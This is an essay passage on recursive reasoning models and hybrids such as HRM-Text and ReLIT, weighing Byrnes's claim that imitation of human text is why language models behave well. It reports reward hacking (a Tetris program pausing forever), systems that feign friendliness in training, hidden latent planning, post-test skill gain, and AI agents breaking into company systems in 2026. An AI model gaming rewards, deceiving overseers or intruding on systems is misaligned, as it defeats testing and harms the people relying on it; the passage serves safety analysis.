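Developers mostly make language models behave well by selecting and strengthening behaviour the models have already learned from people. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that this is why today's models are mostly decent, and that this method won't work for the AI he expects.

Training makes a language model more likely to write whatever came next in the text it was trained on, so it learns to do what it observes. By contrast, a person who watches someone queue for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but won't join the queue unless they want some. A language model therefore acquires human habits along with human skills, while a system that learned only from rewards would learn about people as it learns about anything else in its surroundings.

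Byrnes uses a partly invented example to illustrate how much imitation contributes. In it, a random network has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof of a hard theorem. Imitation, here learning to predict text, raises the chance to 0.1%, and all later training raises it to 30%. Imitation therefore accounts for 47 of the 49.5 powers of ten gained, or 95%. Later training mainly chooses among things the model could already do.

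Without imitation, programmers would have to specify what they want in a reward function, and systems that learn from rewards are good at finding mistakes in it. One program that was supposed to play Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. Rewarding friendly behaviour wouldn't be enough, because a system that is friendly only until it gets an opportunity to misbehave looks the same in training as one that stays friendly. Byrnes thinks systems that learn from rewards are ruthless by default, and he is looking for reward functions that would work like human social instincts.

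TRM learned a difficult skill without any human text, so nobody can give it written principles or ask it to explain itself. But it doesn't learn from rewards for actions, so the worst it can do is fill in a grid wrongly. HRM-Text learned from text that people and language models wrote, so developers should be able to fine-tune it for good behaviour much as they do other language models.

The reply to *Foom & Doom 1* also objects that developers could add imitation to almost any new method, and would do so because it improves results early on. Sapient did this with HRM, training it on existing answers when it wanted the model to handle language. The benefits of human text would be lost only if a method worked better without it, which no recursive reasoner has been shown to do outside puzzles.

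Continuous learning would cause a different problem, because testers examine a model before release and assume that people will use the same model. If its weights kept changing, it could lack a dangerous skill when tested and learn it a month later. HRM, TRM and HRM-Text stop learning when training ends, but other researchers are working on designs that would keep learning. *Mela* (2026), for example, combines recursion in the style of HRM and TRM with a memory that the system consolidates while in use.

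### A reasoning core joined to a language model

Wang and colleagues propose a recursive reasoner with a compact core that plans and computes, and gets its facts from a searchable store of documents or a learned memory. They note that HRM-Text does well on maths after little training on factual material. HRM-Text has no such store yet, so the proposal is a plan for future work. HRM-Text's weaker MMLU score shows why the store would be useful, but not that the combination would work. The core would also need some knowledge to decide which facts to look up and to detect when they are out of date.

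A simpler hybrid attaches a recursive block to an existing language model. Panwar, Singh and Bansal (2026), in *Think Deep, Speak Once*, did this with TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, and called the result ReLIT. TinyLlama reads the question once and produces vectors *x*, which stay fixed. The block then updates a working state *z* and an answer state *y*, which starts as a copy of *x*:

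```
h = combine(x, y, z) + step label
z = Norm(z + block(h))
y = Norm(y + combine(y, z))
```

Each update adds a correction to the old state, whereas TRM replaces the state. TinyLlama's own output layer turns *y* into words. Training adjusts only the new parts and leaves TinyLlama's weights unchanged.

The table compares ReLIT with QwQ-32B, an open language model that reasons in text and has about 30 times as many parameters as TinyLlama. Scores are in percent:

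| Test | ReLIT | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (rules and facts) | 98.6 | 82.4 |
| RuleTaker (rules and facts) | 97.6 | 78.1 |
| HELP (does one sentence follow from another?) | 53.4 | 61.5 |
| TaxiNLI (the same) | 56.3 | 82.0 |
| NaN-NLI (the same, with negation) | 55.2 | 75.6 |

ProofWriter and RuleTaker test what follows from short statements such as "Kind, young things are not smart". They are close to puzzles written in English, and ReLIT was trained on 5,000 examples of each, while QwQ-32B answered from a prompt. ReLIT falls well behind on the tests that depend more on what ordinary sentences mean. It had much less training data for those tests, with 800 examples for HELP and 200 for NaN-NLI, so the lack of data may explain the weaker results as much as the design does.

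ReLIT takes more steps on some tests than on others. Panwar and colleagues treat the settling of its answers as proof of deliberate reasoning, but HRM also settles on wrong grids, so settling isn't proof. In one of their examples, ReLIT was given the statement that Bob is kind and the question of whether Bob is kind. Its answer went from no to yes, back to no, and then to yes.

Two other systems keep more of the language model's normal process. *Penelope* (2026) runs a model's lower layers once and repeats some of the upper ones before the model starts to write. *INTACT* (2026) trains a small encoder to reproduce the effect of a model's early written steps, after which the model continues reasoning in text. The encoder raised accuracy and shortened the text on all four language models tested, and one trained on maths, science and code also helped with common-sense questions. So latent reasoning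 in a hybrid can help with tasks it wasn't trained on, which none of the puzzle networks has shown.

Hybrids come closer than TRM to meeting the conditions for hidden planning, because the language model has knowledge of the world and the added part computes in vectors. *INTACT* acknowledges that its latent blocks can't be interpreted directly as the written steps they replace. The added parts are also small, so someone with an open model could add one without training a language model from scratch.

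Freezing the language model preserves what it learned from human text but doesn't guarantee that it will behave well. In ReLIT, all the model's output has first passed through the new block, and a block trained only to answer logic questions correctly hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Developers would need to repeat their safety tests on the combined system, as they should after any fine-tuning.

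### The case for watching frontier language models

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance expect a smooth path from language models to superintelligence. Even if they are wrong, they have good reasons to focus on these models now.

The serious incidents have involved language models acting as agents. The agents that broke into OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems in 2026 could use tools and pursue a task through many steps. HRM and TRM couldn't have carried out these break-ins, because they can't run commands or send messages.

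Language models are also improving faster than some close observers expected. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks that AI could complete already looked too cautious by early March. Planning for the next language model is therefore urgent even for someone who expects another method to replace language models in ten years.

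Byrnes doesn't dispute this. In February 2026 he told Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he had stopped predicting that language models would plateau, since they clearly keep improving in some ways. He still thinks they struggle with problems far from anything in their training data and will never match people in every respect. He says "Great. Go work on LLM safety" when people tell him that language models may be dangerous even with these limits.

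His reason for working on something else is that if the next method could go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years or less, the safety work has to be finished before the method looks important. Also, when nearly everyone studies language models, one more researcher may achieve more elsewhere. Both points support having some people work on systems that learn from rewards or never stop learning, but they are much weaker reasons to study HRM and TRM, which do neither.

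TRM is small enough to examine on one graphics processor. Researchers can use it to test tools for reading a looped state before trying them on language models that loop, such as Inkling 2 Mini and, reportedly, Astra.
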